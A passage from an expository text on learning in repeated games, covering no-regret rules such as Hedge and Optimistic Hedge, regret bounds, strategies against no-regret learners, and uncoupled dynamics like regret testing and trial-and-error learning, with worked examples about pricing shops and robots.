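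The joint version of R-MAX depends even more on the partner being a copy, because each player infers the other's actions from its own calculations instead of observing them. If player 2 always plays c, player 1 believes it is testing nine joint actions when it is really testing three. Its model is wrong about player 2's actions but right about the payoffs from its own, so it settles on b, the best reply to c. A partner that is still changing can cause lasting losses. Suppose player 2 plays a when player 1 first tests (a, a), and later moves to b. Player 1 has stored 11 for that joint action and keeps playing a, losing 30 per round. The version for players without an agreed order detects that its average is too low and switches to another order, but every order it tries still assumes that the partner is a copy.

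## No-regret learners in repeated games

Optimistic Q-learning and the joint version of R-MAX work only with suitable partners. A no-regret rule gives its user a guarantee that holds whatever the other players do. Let xᵗ be the players' policies in round t, and let uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢᵗ) be the expected payoff that action a would have brought player i in that round. After T rounds, the player's total regret is

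Regᵢ(T) = max_a Σₜ [ uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(xᵗ) ].

A rule has no regret if Regᵢ(T)/T falls to zero or below as T grows, however the others behave. The best-known example is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, which plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η × the total payoff the action would have earned if played in every round so far). With d actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a suitable step size η keeps total regret below √(T log d / 2). No rule can guarantee regret of lower order than √T against an adversary who chooses the payoffs.

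Hedge is uncoupled, but it requires the payoffs that unplayed actions would have earned. Peter Auer and colleagues found a variant that uses only the payoff of the action played, so a radically uncoupled rule can also have no regret. The variant's regret bound is larger than Hedge's by a factor of about √d.

### Why any mixture of rules is enough

Take a record of T rounds. Pick one round at random, each with the same chance, and draw every player's action from the policy it used in that round. This procedure defines the average play. If player i committed in advance to action a while the others followed the average play, its expected gain would be

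(1/T) Σₜ [ uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(xᵗ) ] ≤ Regᵢ(T)/T.

If no player's total regret over T rounds exceeds R, no player can gain more than R/T per round by committing to a fixed action, and the average play is within R/T of a coarse correlated equilibrium. As T grows, the average play approaches the set of these equilibria, though it may keep moving within the set.

The proof uses only the regret of each player's learning rule. One shop can run Hedge while its rival runs a different no-regret program with other settings, and neither has to know that the other exists. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) explain in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that the argument does not carry over directly to games with many states, where a deviation also changes which states come up.

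The players randomise independently within each round, so the correlation between their actions comes from their shared history. Suppose the two drivers at the crossing settle into taking turns, with driver 1 going in odd rounds and driver 2 in even ones. Picking one of these rounds at random and having both drivers repeat what they did in it reproduces the traffic light, and each earns 0.5 on average. If each driver picked a round separately, each would go half the time, independently of the other. They would crash a quarter of the time, and each would earn (1 − 10)/4 = −2.25 on average. Players don't need to pick past rounds while they are learning, but they need a shared random number to play the equilibrium afresh.

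### What low regret leaves open

In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their separate average policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error no larger than the sum of their average regrets. In other games, players can have no regret while their average play is far from a Nash equilibrium. In Shapley's game, each player picks one of three numbers. One player wants to match the other's number, and the other wants to be one ahead. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random, and each earns 1/3. If average play is instead spread evenly over the six pairs of numbers in which somebody earns 1, each player earns 1/2. Always choosing the same number would earn only 1/3, so neither player has regret. The three pairs in which nobody earns anything never occur, although they make up a third of play in the Nash equilibrium.

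Here low regret did better than Nash equilibrium, but it can also keep players in a bad outcome. In the price war, the low price always earns at least 0.2 more than the high one, so a shop with total regret R can spend at most 5R rounds at the high price. Any two no-regret shops therefore end up earning a total of 0.4 per round between them, when they could earn 1.

Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, use a condition due to Tim Roughgarden to limit such losses. Let W(s) be the players' total payoff at the joint action s, and let OPT be its highest value. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if some joint action s* satisfies

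Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·OPT − μ·W(s) for every s.

A player with no regret does at least as well as if it had always played its part of s*. Adding this up over players and rounds shows that the average total payoff is at least λ/(1 + μ) times OPT, minus a term that goes to zero as the regrets do. In the price war, taking s* to be the low price for both shops gives λ = 0.4 and μ = 0. The guarantee is then 40% of the best total, which is exactly what the shops get.

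Low regret would have helped the two robots that kept colliding at the doors. Each earned nothing, while always choosing the same door would have earned 0.5 per round, so their regret grew without limit. But if two copies of Hedge start with the same policy and see exact expected payoffs, their policies stay identical, so they succeed at most half the time. Copies that start by choosing each door with probability one half keep doing so forever and have no regret.

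### How slow movement makes payoffs predictable

A common rule does not improve this limit, but it can bring players to it much sooner. The √T bound protects against payoffs that change arbitrarily. Among learners in a fixed game, the payoffs of a player's actions change only when the other players change their policies, and learners with small step sizes do so slowly. The last round is then a good forecast of the next. Optimistic Hedge uses this forecast by counting the latest payoff twice:

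xᵗ⁺¹(a) ∝ exp( η [ u¹(a) + … + uᵗ(a) + uᵗ(a) ] ).

In matching pennies, for example, plain gradient steps move the players away from the equilibrium. The optimistic version steps along twice the latest gradient minus the previous one. For a small step size η, each round then multiplies the players' squared distance from the equilibrium by about 1 − 16η², and they spiral inwards.

Syrgkanis and colleagues captured the general effect in a bound that they call "regret bounded by variation in utilities":

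Regᵢ(T) ≤ α + β Σₜ ‖uᵢᵗ − uᵢᵗ⁻¹‖² − γ Σₜ ‖xᵢᵗ − xᵢᵗ⁻¹‖².

The first sum measures how much the player's payoffs change from round to round, taking the largest change over its actions. The second measures how much the player's policy changes. For Optimistic Hedge, α = log d / η, β = η and γ = 1/(4η). Plain Hedge has no such bound, because its middle term grows with the payoffs rather than with their changes.

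Suppose n players all use Optimistic Hedge. No policy moves by more than 2η in a round. A player's expected payoffs are averages over the policies of the n − 1 others, so they change by at most 2η(n − 1). Putting this into the bound and dropping the negative term gives

Regᵢ(T) ≤ log d / η + 4η³(n − 1)²T.

A small η makes the first term large because the player learns slowly, and a large η makes the other players less predictable. With η = (n − 1)^(−1/2) T^(−1/4), regret is at most (log d + 4)√(n − 1) T^(1/4), which is far below √T for long games.

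The negative term gives a stronger bound on the players' total regret. A player's payoffs vary a lot only when opponents change their strategies a lot, and those changes lower the opponents' own regret bounds. If η = 1/(2(n − 1)), adding the bounds cancels the two effects, and the sum of all regrets stays below 2n(n − 1) log d for any number of rounds. This does not bound each player's regret, because a regret of −500 for one player could offset +502 for another.

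### Rates for a million rounds

Later work focused on individual regret. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, proved that if every player uses Optimistic Hedge, each player's regret grows at most as n log d (log T)⁴. Their proof shows that in self-play, payoffs change slowly, the changes in those changes are smaller still, and so on for many orders. Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025), in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism*, reduced the rate to n (log d)² log T. They used a step size that shrinks when a player's regret becomes too negative, so that negative regret can no longer offset another player's large positive regret.

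*Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) gave a rule that keeps each player's regret below a constant however long the game lasts, and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) independently gave another. Both rules forecast payoffs from more past rounds, and the forecast becomes more complicated as the number of players grows. The best explicit bound as of late 2026 comes from *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026). Its rule looks back only one round and multiplies each action's weight by a factor slightly above or below 1, depending on how well the action just did. This keeps every player's regret below 96√n (2 + log d) at every T.

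The third column below omits constants and any dependence on the numbers of players and actions, and uses natural logarithms. The last column includes the constants for two players with two actions each. A dash marks a rate given here without its constant.

| Guarantee | Growth with T | At T = 1,000,000 | With constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge against any opponents | √T | 1,000 | 589 |
| Optimistic Hedge in self-play, 2015 bound | T^(1/4) | 32 | 148 |
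| Optimistic Hedge in self-play, 2021 bound | (log T)⁴ | 36,431 | – |
| Cautious optimism in self-play, 2025 | log T | 14 | – |
| Optimistic Hedge in self-play, 2026 bound | log T | 14 | about 118,000 |
| Multiplicative optimism in self-play, 2026 | constant | 1 | 366 |

If constants are ignored, the 2021 bound is worse than the adversarial one at a million rounds. It falls below √T only after about 200 billion rounds, and below T^(1/4) only after about 10²⁹. If constants are included, the 2015 bound is the best in the table, and the constant bound becomes lower only after about 37 million rounds. Liu and colleagues' constant for this small game is about 2 × 10⁴¹, though they did not try to keep it small. These figures are upper limits that hold in every game, and actual regret may be much lower. Still, they suggest that for a shop that reprices daily, or even every minute, the newest theorems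 add little to the 2015 guarantee.

The figure of 118,000 comes from *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026), which gives a new proof of a rate first established in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026). *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) proves that plain Optimistic Hedge can also achieve constant regret, but the proof does not show how the constant depends on the size of the game.

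Dagan and colleagues found that with two players, a step size proportional to 1/d keeps regret at order d log d forever. With three, the same step size makes regret grow in proportion to T in some games with many actions, even though all the players run the same rule with the same settings from the same start. This happens because optimism helps only against slow oscillations. A small oscillation in payoffs changes the slope of regret in proportion to 1/2 − cos ω, where ω is its frequency, so cycles longer than six rounds reduce regret and shorter ones increase it. In their three-player game, two players fall into a cycle of four rounds, and the third player's forecasts are always out of phase with it.

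### Beating a no-regret learner

Fast rates require players to keep using rules from a particular family, but a player may earn more by switching to a rule outside it. In the following game, each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner: left | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer: up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Optimizer: down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up always earns the optimizer 1 more than down, so if both players use no-regret rules, they end at up and left and earn 1 each. Suppose the optimizer instead plays down 51% of the time in every round. Right is now slightly better for the learner, so the learner comes to play it, and the optimizer earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. The optimizer's regret grows by 0.51 per round, because always playing up against right would earn 3. But the learner plays right only because the optimizer plays down so often, and would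 go back to left if the optimizer always played up. Regret takes the other player's behaviour as given, so a player can have very large regret and still earn more than twice as much as a player with none. Whichever no-regret rules the two players use, the optimizer gains by switching to this strategy.

The most that the optimizer can get by committing to a fixed policy, with the learner best-responding, is its Stackelberg value. Here it is 2.5. Under mild conditions on the game, an optimizer can secure this value against any no-regret learner, as *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) notes. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, showed that it can sometimes do better still against mean-based learners, which almost never play an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best. Hedge is one of them. A game with three actions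 for the learner shows how:

| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer: up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer: down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0, since right is a best response only if the optimizer plays up at least half the time, and its average payoff is then at most 0. It can do better by playing up for the first half of the game and down for the second. The learner plays left in the first half, after which the total payoffs for its actions are 0.05T for left, −0.5T for middle and 0 for right. Left's total falls to 0 within the next 0.05T rounds, and right then has the highest total until the end, because middle needs the whole second half to get back to 0. The optimizer receives 2 in each of the last 0.45T rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

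The learner has no regret at the end, since no fixed action would have earned more than 0. It does have swap regret, which measures the gain from replacing every use of one action with another. Playing middle whenever it played right would have earned it 0.45T. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that an optimizer cannot beat its Stackelberg value if the learner has no swap regret, if the game is constant-sum, or if the learner has only two actions.

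The optimizer must know the learner's payoffs, but not which mean-based rule the learner runs, because the same plan works against all of them. Finding the best plan is difficult, and *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) lists as an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find it. Several learners can also be harder to lead than one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimizer receives less than its Stackelberg value. The optimizer can still guarantee a version of that value in which the learners respond with a correlated equilibrium.

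### Learning rules in equilibrium

In the early 2000s, Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed that the learning rules themselves should be in equilibrium. In an efficient learning equilibrium, after a polynomial number of rounds, players who follow the prescribed rules receive about what a Nash equilibrium would give them, and a player who switched to another rule would gain at most a negligible amount. Both conditions must hold for every game in a class, because the players do not know in advance which one they are playing.

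They proved that such rules exist for repeated games in which everyone observes all actions and payoffs. The players try the joint actions in a prescribed order, compute an equilibrium from what they have seen, and play it. If one player departs from the plan, the others keep its payoff as low as they can. In the first game above, if the optimizer switched to down, the learner would play left, which limits the optimizer to 1, no more than it had before. A no-regret learner cannot make this threat, because playing left against an optimizer who mostly plays down causes regret.

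A second version is designed to reach the highest total payoff. In the price war it can keep shops at the high price, because a shop that undercuts gains 0.3 once and then loses 0.3 in every round of punishment.

Efficient learning equilibria require players to have much more in common than no-regret rules do. The players must know of one another, follow the same exploration schedule and choose the same equilibrium. If two shops run different efficient learning equilibria, each may treat the other as a deviator and punish it. Brafman and Tennenholtz showed that such equilibria do not always exist when players cannot see one another's payoffs.

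### When players leave the common rule

Players can sometimes achieve the fast rates with different algorithms. Syrgkanis and colleagues' theorem allows this as long as each algorithm satisfies their bound and the constants have a common limit. In *Cautious Optimism*, Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025) also obtain log T regret when players choose different regularizers, the terms that keep a policy from changing too abruptly. But all players still need to update in every round, see the exact expected payoff of each action, and use step sizes suited to the number of players.

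These step sizes can lead to high regret if the opponents behave arbitrarily. The 2015 setting for two players, η = T^(−1/4), allows regret of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 in a million rounds. Designers can add a safeguard that detects behaviour impossible in self-play and reduces the step size when it appears. Soleymani and Piliouras's safeguard never activates if everyone follows the rule, and otherwise adds at most 21√(T(2 + log d)) to the bound. This addition is of order √T, but for two actions and a million rounds it is about 34,500, much more than Hedge's entire bound of 589.

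*Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2024) gives regret bounds that depend on how far players deviate from the prescribed algorithm. In zero-sum games, ignoring logarithmic factors, a player's bound grows linearly with its own total deviation and with the square root of its opponent's. Over a million rounds, a total deviation of 10,000 adds about 10,000 to the bound if it is the player's own and about 100 if it is the opponent's. Tsuchiya and colleagues see this as an incentive to follow the algorithm. That argument is reasonable in zero-sum games, because a no-regret opponent keeps any player's long-run average payoff near the value of the game. In other games, a player can earn more by deviating, despite the regret, as the optimizer did.

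A player that does not know how many other players there are cannot choose the step size that the fast rates require. It can still keep its regret on the order of √T over T rounds by running Hedge, or Auer's version of Hedge if it sees only the payoffs it receives.

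## Repeated games against unknown opponents

No-regret players are only guaranteed to approach a game's coarse correlated equilibria, which are easier to reach than its Nash equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth uncoupled dynamics reach Nash equilibrium in every game. Players can overcome this limitation by using randomness and memory, and some rules that use them work even for a player who does not know that it has opponents. But these rules are close to random search, and their guarantees still require all players to follow the same procedure.

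### Why smooth learners fail

In the 2003 model, time is continuous. If x lists all the players' current policies and uᵢ is player i's payoff function, an uncoupled dynamic has the form

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ).

Player i sees everyone's exact policies and may use its own payoff function in any way, not only to seek higher payoffs. The theorem covers deterministic, continuously differentiable dynamics that depend on current policies but not on the date or past play. It also requires small deviations from the equilibrium to die out exponentially, which means that every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of F at the equilibrium has a negative real part. Hart and Mas-Colell constructed a game for which no uncoupled dynamic of this kind reaches equilibrium in every nearby game, however small the neighborhood, even though each of these games has only one equilibrium.

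One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, who each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who succeeds gets aᵢ for heads and 1 for tails, where aᵢ is close to 1, and a player who fails gets nothing. In the only equilibrium all three randomise, so each must be indifferent between heads and tails. If xᵢ is player i's probability of heads, player 3 is indifferent when a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, so

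x₁ = a₃ / (1 + a₃).

Player 1's equilibrium policy therefore depends on player 3's payoff, which player 1 cannot see.

If every aᵢ is 1, all three play heads half the time. If a₃ rises to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability becomes 0.524 and the others' stay at 0.5. A successful dynamic must come to rest at (0.524, 0.5, 0.5) in the changed game. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so player 1 must also stay at 0.524 when the others play 0.5 in the original game, even though that point is not an equilibrium there. The same is true for every x₁ near 0.5, so player 1 does not move back toward 0.5 when it alone has deviated, and the derivative of F₁ with respect to x₁ is zero. By the same argument, all three diagonal entries of the matrix of derivatives are zero. Their sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts.

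The theorem holds even if all the players run the same rule F at the same speed from the same starting point, and know that they do. Player 1 would then know how player 3 reacts to any given payoffs, but not what player 3's payoffs are.

Players can do better if they react to more than current policies. Let dᵢ = xᵢ − 1/2. If each player follows its payoff gradient at a suitable speed, then d₁ changes at the rate −d₂, d₂ at −d₃ and d₃ at −d₁, and almost any deviation eventually grows like e^(t/2). If each player reacts instead to the next player's deviation plus its current rate of change, all deviations shrink like e^(−t/2). A player can estimate that rate by storing a recent average of the other's policy, and this stored average makes the dynamic "higher-order". *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026)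 summarises the work of Jeff Shamma and co-authors on such dynamics: for any isolated equilibrium in which players use all their actions, some higher-order gradient dynamic converges to it from nearby starting points, but no single one works in every game. Somebody would therefore have to choose a dynamic that suits the game, which may require information about several players' payoffs.

### One more round of memory

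*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) lets players act in rounds and randomise. Players could try joint actions at random and stop when they reach an equilibrium, but no player can recognise an equilibrium alone because each knows only whether its own action is a best response.

If players remember only the last round, this search can fail. In the game below, the only pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises, is (c, c). Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

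| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b | Player 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: a | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1: b | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1: c | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

A player who is best-responding has to repeat its action because the other player may be best-responding too, in which case they are already at the equilibrium. In every cell except (c, c), exactly one player is best-responding, so only the other can move. Reaching (c, c) from (a, c) would require player 1 to switch, and reaching it from (c, a) would require player 2 to switch, but in each case that player is already best-responding. Players who start anywhere else therefore never reach (c, c).

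A simple rule with two rounds of memory reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one. If the last two rounds were identical and a player's action was a best response, the player repeats it. Otherwise the player picks an action at random. Players who have played an equilibrium twice in a row therefore keep playing it, while after any other repeated joint action at least one player picks at random. Because all players must check their own actions at the same time after a repetition, the rule requires them to move in the same rounds and treat repetitions in the same way.

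The search is slow. Suppose ten players have two actions each, and only one of the 1,024 joint actions is an equilibrium. They have to play it by chance twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average. With twenty players, it takes about a trillion.

More memory can replace randomness. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues, 2014) gives a deterministic uncoupled rule that remembers three rounds and finds a pure equilibrium whenever there is one. But without randomness, the players need different roles. Two robots that run the same deterministic rule from the same state always choose the same door, so a deterministic method that works in the door example must treat them differently.

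If a game has only mixed equilibria, in which players randomise, players can look for a block of rounds that has just repeated. Each player checks whether its action frequencies in the block are nearly a best response to the others' frequencies, and if so continues the pattern. With a refined version of this method, long-run play approaches an approximate equilibrium. But Hart and Mas-Colell also proved that if players recall only the last R rounds, no method makes their round-by-round policies settle near equilibrium in every game. Players who keep randomising will at some point produce R identical rounds by chance, and a player can't tell these from R rounds of a pure equilibrium in another game. Players succeed if they can also record that the search is over.

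Memory matters in a different way in quantum games, where a player's policy is the state of a physical system. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong studied two players, Alice and Bob, who receive copies of each other's systems but no description of them. Bob has one best state whatever Alice does, and Alice's best response is a kind of mirror image of it. In the classical version, Alice sees Bob's action and responds, so play reaches equilibrium within two rounds. But no physical device can produce the mirror image of an unknown quantum state. Without memory, Alice fails even if Bob's state is one of only four. With two classical bits, she can store a guess, test it on each new copy and change it when a test fails. By the paper's bound, this brings the error below 0.01 within 86 rounds. No finite memory is enough if Bob's state can be any pure state of a single qubit. Bob could avoid the problem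 by playing the mirror image himself in the first round, but he would have to know that Alice needed the signal.

### Regret testing

All the rules so far use the other players' actions. Foster and Young designed regret testing for a player who sees only its own payoffs. They describe the player as a person who lives alone and chooses actions by drawing tickets from a hat. Each ticket names an action, so the proportions of tickets in the hat are the player's policy. A hat with 100 tickets can represent any policy whose probabilities are whole percentages.

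1. A "day" has s rounds. In each round, the player draws a ticket, plays the action on it and puts the ticket back.
2. In a small random share λ of rounds, the player ignores the hat and picks an action at random, like somebody distracted by a telephone call.
3. At the end of the day, the player compares its average payoff in ordinary rounds with the average payoff of each action in the distracted rounds.
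4. If some action did better than the hat by more than a tolerance τ, the player picks a new hat at random, and every possible hat has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise it keeps the hat for another day.

If both shops in the price war have hats with only high-price tickets, each earns about 0.5 in ordinary rounds and 0.8 when it tests the low price, so each picks a new hat. If both hats have only low-price tickets, each shop earns about 0.2 in ordinary rounds and nothing when it tests the high price, so both keep their hats. With a tolerance of 0.05, a shop keeps its hat if the share of high-price tickets is below a limit, which is between 17% and 25% depending on its rival's hat.

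Foster and Young proved that two regret testers in a finite game will, at any late enough date, be within ε of a Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. Away from equilibrium, at least one player is likely to change hats at the end of the day. If only one is dissatisfied, it may draw a hat that makes the other dissatisfied too, after which both may draw equilibrium hats on the same day. The chance of this may be tiny, but it has a lower limit that does not depend on the length of the day. Near equilibrium, a player changes hats only if its averages are badly off by chance, and the probability of this is at most

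12m · exp(−λτ²s / 256m),

where m is the larger number of actions and λ and τ are the smaller of the players' values. Longer days make false alarms rarer without lowering the chance that each day's search succeeds. If days are long enough, the players spend far more time near equilibrium than they spend searching.

The proof requires very long days. With two actions per player, payoffs between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, it needs a tolerance of about 0.0002, hats with about 54,000 tickets, and days of about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ rounds, or 21 billion years at one round per second. These settings are sufficient but not necessary, and much shorter days may work in practice. By comparison, Hedge guarantees average regret below 0.1 after 35 rounds if a player has two actions and sees what each would have earned.

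### Do the days have to match?

A regret tester does not need to know that anyone else exists, but in the theorem both players have the same s and run their tests at the same moments. Foster and Young remark that players need not change hats simultaneously. A dissatisfied player could change with some fixed probability and otherwise wait a day, and players could base their tests on different numbers of past days. In both variants, the players still count time in the same days.

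If shop 2 changes its hat in the middle of shop 1's day, shop 1's averages mix payoffs earned against two policies. Some mixing is evidently harmless, because a player who uses several days of data also faces it. So the proof could probably be extended to days that start at different times, if their lengths stay in a simple ratio, but Foster and Young do not prove this.

A common day length must also be long enough for every player. The minimum s depends on the players' smallest tolerance and smallest share of distracted rounds, and on how finely their hats divide probabilities. The tolerance must also be small relative to a quantity that depends on both players' payoffs, unless some player has an action that is always a best response. A shop that knows of no rival cannot check these conditions.

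Foster and Young removed the condition on payoffs with an "annealed" version, in which the settings become stricter over time and play converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria. All players share the same stage and move to the next one on randomly chosen days, so players who do not know of each other would have to receive the same random signal.

*Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* (Germano and Lugosi, 2007) extended the method to any number of players. Even a satisfied player now occasionally draws a new policy. The settings tighten on a fixed schedule that does not depend on the game, and after each change a satisfied player searches only near its last policy. In almost all games, the players' policies then converge to a single Nash equilibrium with probability one. In the remaining games, they converge to an approximate equilibrium if players first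 add small random amounts to their own payoffs.

Players can do all this using only their own payoffs, with test rounds like Foster and Young's. But Germano and Lugosi acknowledge that the method needs "a certain amount of coordination", because all players use the same settings and change policies only at the ends of synchronised periods. A fixed schedule removes the need for a common random signal, but the players still have to start it at the same time.

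### Trial and error with moods

For a player that sees only its own payoffs, a simpler approach is to try another action occasionally and keep it if it gives a higher payoff. According to slides posted by Brookings (2016), if all players do this and experiment rarely enough, they play a Nash equilibrium nearly all the time in any weakly acyclic game. In other games, players who keep switching to better actions can cycle through the same combinations of actions.

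In *Learning by trial and error* (Young, 2009), a player reacts differently to changes in its payoff depending on whether it caused them. Each player has one of four moods, and remembers a benchmark action and the payoff it expects from that action.

| Mood | What the player does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Plays the benchmark action, but tries another with small probability ε | Adopts the new action and payoff if the trial paid more. If its payoff changed without a trial, becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall |
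| Hopeful | Plays the benchmark action | Becomes content with a higher benchmark payoff if the rise lasts, content as before if it has gone, and watchful if the payoff is now below the benchmark |
| Watchful | Plays the benchmark action | Becomes discontent if the fall lasts, content as before if it has gone, and hopeful if the payoff is now above the benchmark |
| Discontent | Plays a random action | Adopts this action and its payoff as benchmarks and becomes content, with a probability that rises with the payoff. Otherwise stays discontent |

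Suppose both shops are content with the high price and a benchmark of 0.5. Shop 1 tries the low price, earns 0.8 and keeps that price. Shop 2's payoff falls to 0, so it becomes watchful, then discontent, and starts trying prices at random. Shop 1 then becomes discontent too, and both shops may search for a while before they settle on the low price with a benchmark of 0.2.

If shop 1 now tries the high price, it earns nothing and goes back to the low one. Shop 2 earns 0.8 for one round and becomes hopeful, but in the next round its payoff is 0.2 again and it returns to being content. One experiment cannot move the players away from the equilibrium. Two in quick succession can, but the probability of that is of order ε². But a single profitable experiment is enough to upset any joint action that is not an equilibrium. If ε is small, the players therefore spend nearly all their time at an equilibrium.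 Young proved this for games that have at least one pure equilibrium and generic payoffs, meaning no exact ties.

The hopeful and watchful moods last one round at a time because the other players' failed experiments also last one round. If shop 1 held each experiment for two rounds, shop 2 would take the temporary 0.8 as its new benchmark, then become discontent after its payoff had been back at 0.2 for two rounds.

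### Exact and approximate equilibria

Young's players keep experimenting, so they never stay at an equilibrium for good. *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Babichenko, 2012) proves that no radically uncoupled rule makes play settle at a pure equilibrium with probability one in almost all the games that have one. An earlier version of the paper also proves that players with finite memory cannot even make the share of rounds spent at pure equilibria approach 100% with probability one in almost all such games. Young's theorem is compatible with this because the share it guarantees can be as close to 100% as desired, but stays below it for any fixed rate of experimentation.

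Babichenko gave radically uncoupled rules that do reach approximate equilibria with probability one. A player who sees only its own payoffs has to try an action to learn its current payoff, and each trial interrupts a pure equilibrium. But a policy that tries every action with a tiny probability can still be part of an approximate equilibrium. Germano and Lugosi's result is also consistent with the impossibility theorem, because in their method the intended policies converge while players who see only their own payoffs keep making test moves. The equilibrium they reach may also be mixed, even if the game has a pure one.

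Rules that use the other players' actions can succeed more often if they do not have to work in every game. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) studied games without ties that have a pure equilibrium. They showed that in all but a small fraction of these games, a sequence of single-player best responses can lead from any joint action that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. In those games, simple uncoupled rules reach a pure equilibrium with probability one. Real games are not drawn at random from all possible payoff tables, so the exceptions may be more common among them.

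### Why the search takes so long

The rules that succeed in the general case can all reach every policy or joint action, and they stop, or nearly stop, when every player is satisfied. Hart and Mas-Colell call exhaustive experimentation a key ingredient. In the three-player game with heads and tails, even the mild requirement that players never choose their currently worse action rules out convergence. With only two actions, it forces players to best-respond in every round, which makes them cycle.

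Germano and Lugosi estimate that their players need on the order of (1/ε)^C rounds to get within ε of equilibrium, where C grows at least in proportion to the total number of actions across all players. If C equalled that total, halving ε would multiply the number of rounds by 16 for two players with two actions each, and by about a million for ten such players.

No uncoupled rule can avoid this growth in general. Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that the amount of information players must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. Their argument for pure equilibria uses a standard problem in which two people each hold a list and must find out whether the lists overlap. In the worst case, they have to exchange about as many bits as the lists have entries. Hart and Mansour encode each list in the payoffs of half the players, so that a pure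 equilibrium exists only where the lists overlap. The number of entries in these lists is exponential in the number of players. A player with two actions can convey at most one bit per round through its choice, so the number of rounds must also grow exponentially.

This lower bound applies even if the players have agreed on a procedure in advance and share a clock, roles and random numbers. Players can follow a common rule for exchanging information about their payoffs, but in the worst case they would have to exchange too much. Hart and Mansour found that the amount of information players must exchange to reach a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially with the number of players.

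### What the players share, and what happens without it

| Procedure | What a player observes | What the players reach | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round memory | All actions | A pure equilibrium, if there is one | Rule and rounds |
| Regret testing | Own actions and payoffs | An approximate equilibrium most of the time, with two players | Rule and days |
| Annealed regret testing | Own actions and payoffs | The set of Nash equilibria, in probability, with two players | Rule, days and a random signal |
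| Germano and Lugosi's version | Own actions and payoffs | One Nash equilibrium in almost all games | Rule, periods and the schedule of settings |
| Trial and error | Own actions and payoffs | A pure equilibrium most of the time, in generic games that have one | Rule and rounds |

None of these theorems covers a regret tester whose rival runs Hedge or another rule that keeps changing its policy. If the rival's policy is fixed, regret testing still works, because the player keeps searching until it has a hat that no single action beats by much more than the player's tolerance. Trial-and-error learning can fail even against a fixed policy. If the rival charges the high price in a random half of all rounds, a shop that charges the low price earns 0.8 in some rounds and 0.2 in others. The shop repeatedly mistakes these changes for lasting ones, becomes discontent, and goes back to trying the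 high price, although the low price is always better. The rule with two rounds of memory has the same weakness, since it returns to random choice whenever the rival's action changes.

One player's settings can also make the guarantee fail for every player. If shop 2's days are too short for its tolerance, chance differences between its averages will make it change hats even at an equilibrium. This changes shop 1's payoffs, so shop 1 may start searching too, even if it chose its settings carefully.

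A player who knows that its opponent is a regret tester may also gain by using another rule. The optimizer led a no-regret learner to play right by playing down in just over half of all rounds, and it can use a similar strategy here. If the optimizer plays down 60% of the time, a regret tester with a tolerance of 0.05 settles on a hat with at most about a quarter of its tickets marked left. Apart from the occasional test round, the optimizer then earns at least about 1.9 per round, compared with 1 at the equilibrium.

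## Zero-sum stochastic games and the choice of learning speeds

Regret testers search almost at random because their rule has to work in every game. In a two-player zero-sum game, players can reach equilibrium by following their own payoffs. In one example of a zero-sum stochastic game, two players play matching pennies for 1 at one table and for 10 at another. The coins they show affect which table comes next, so a player's best choice depends on what it expects to win at the next table. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that every zero-sum stochastic game has a value, an amount that one player can guarantee itself on average and that the other can keep it from exceeding.

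Proofs that independent learners find this value usually need two learning speeds. Either one player learns much more slowly than the other, or each player updates some of its own estimates more slowly than the rest.

### One slow player and one fast player

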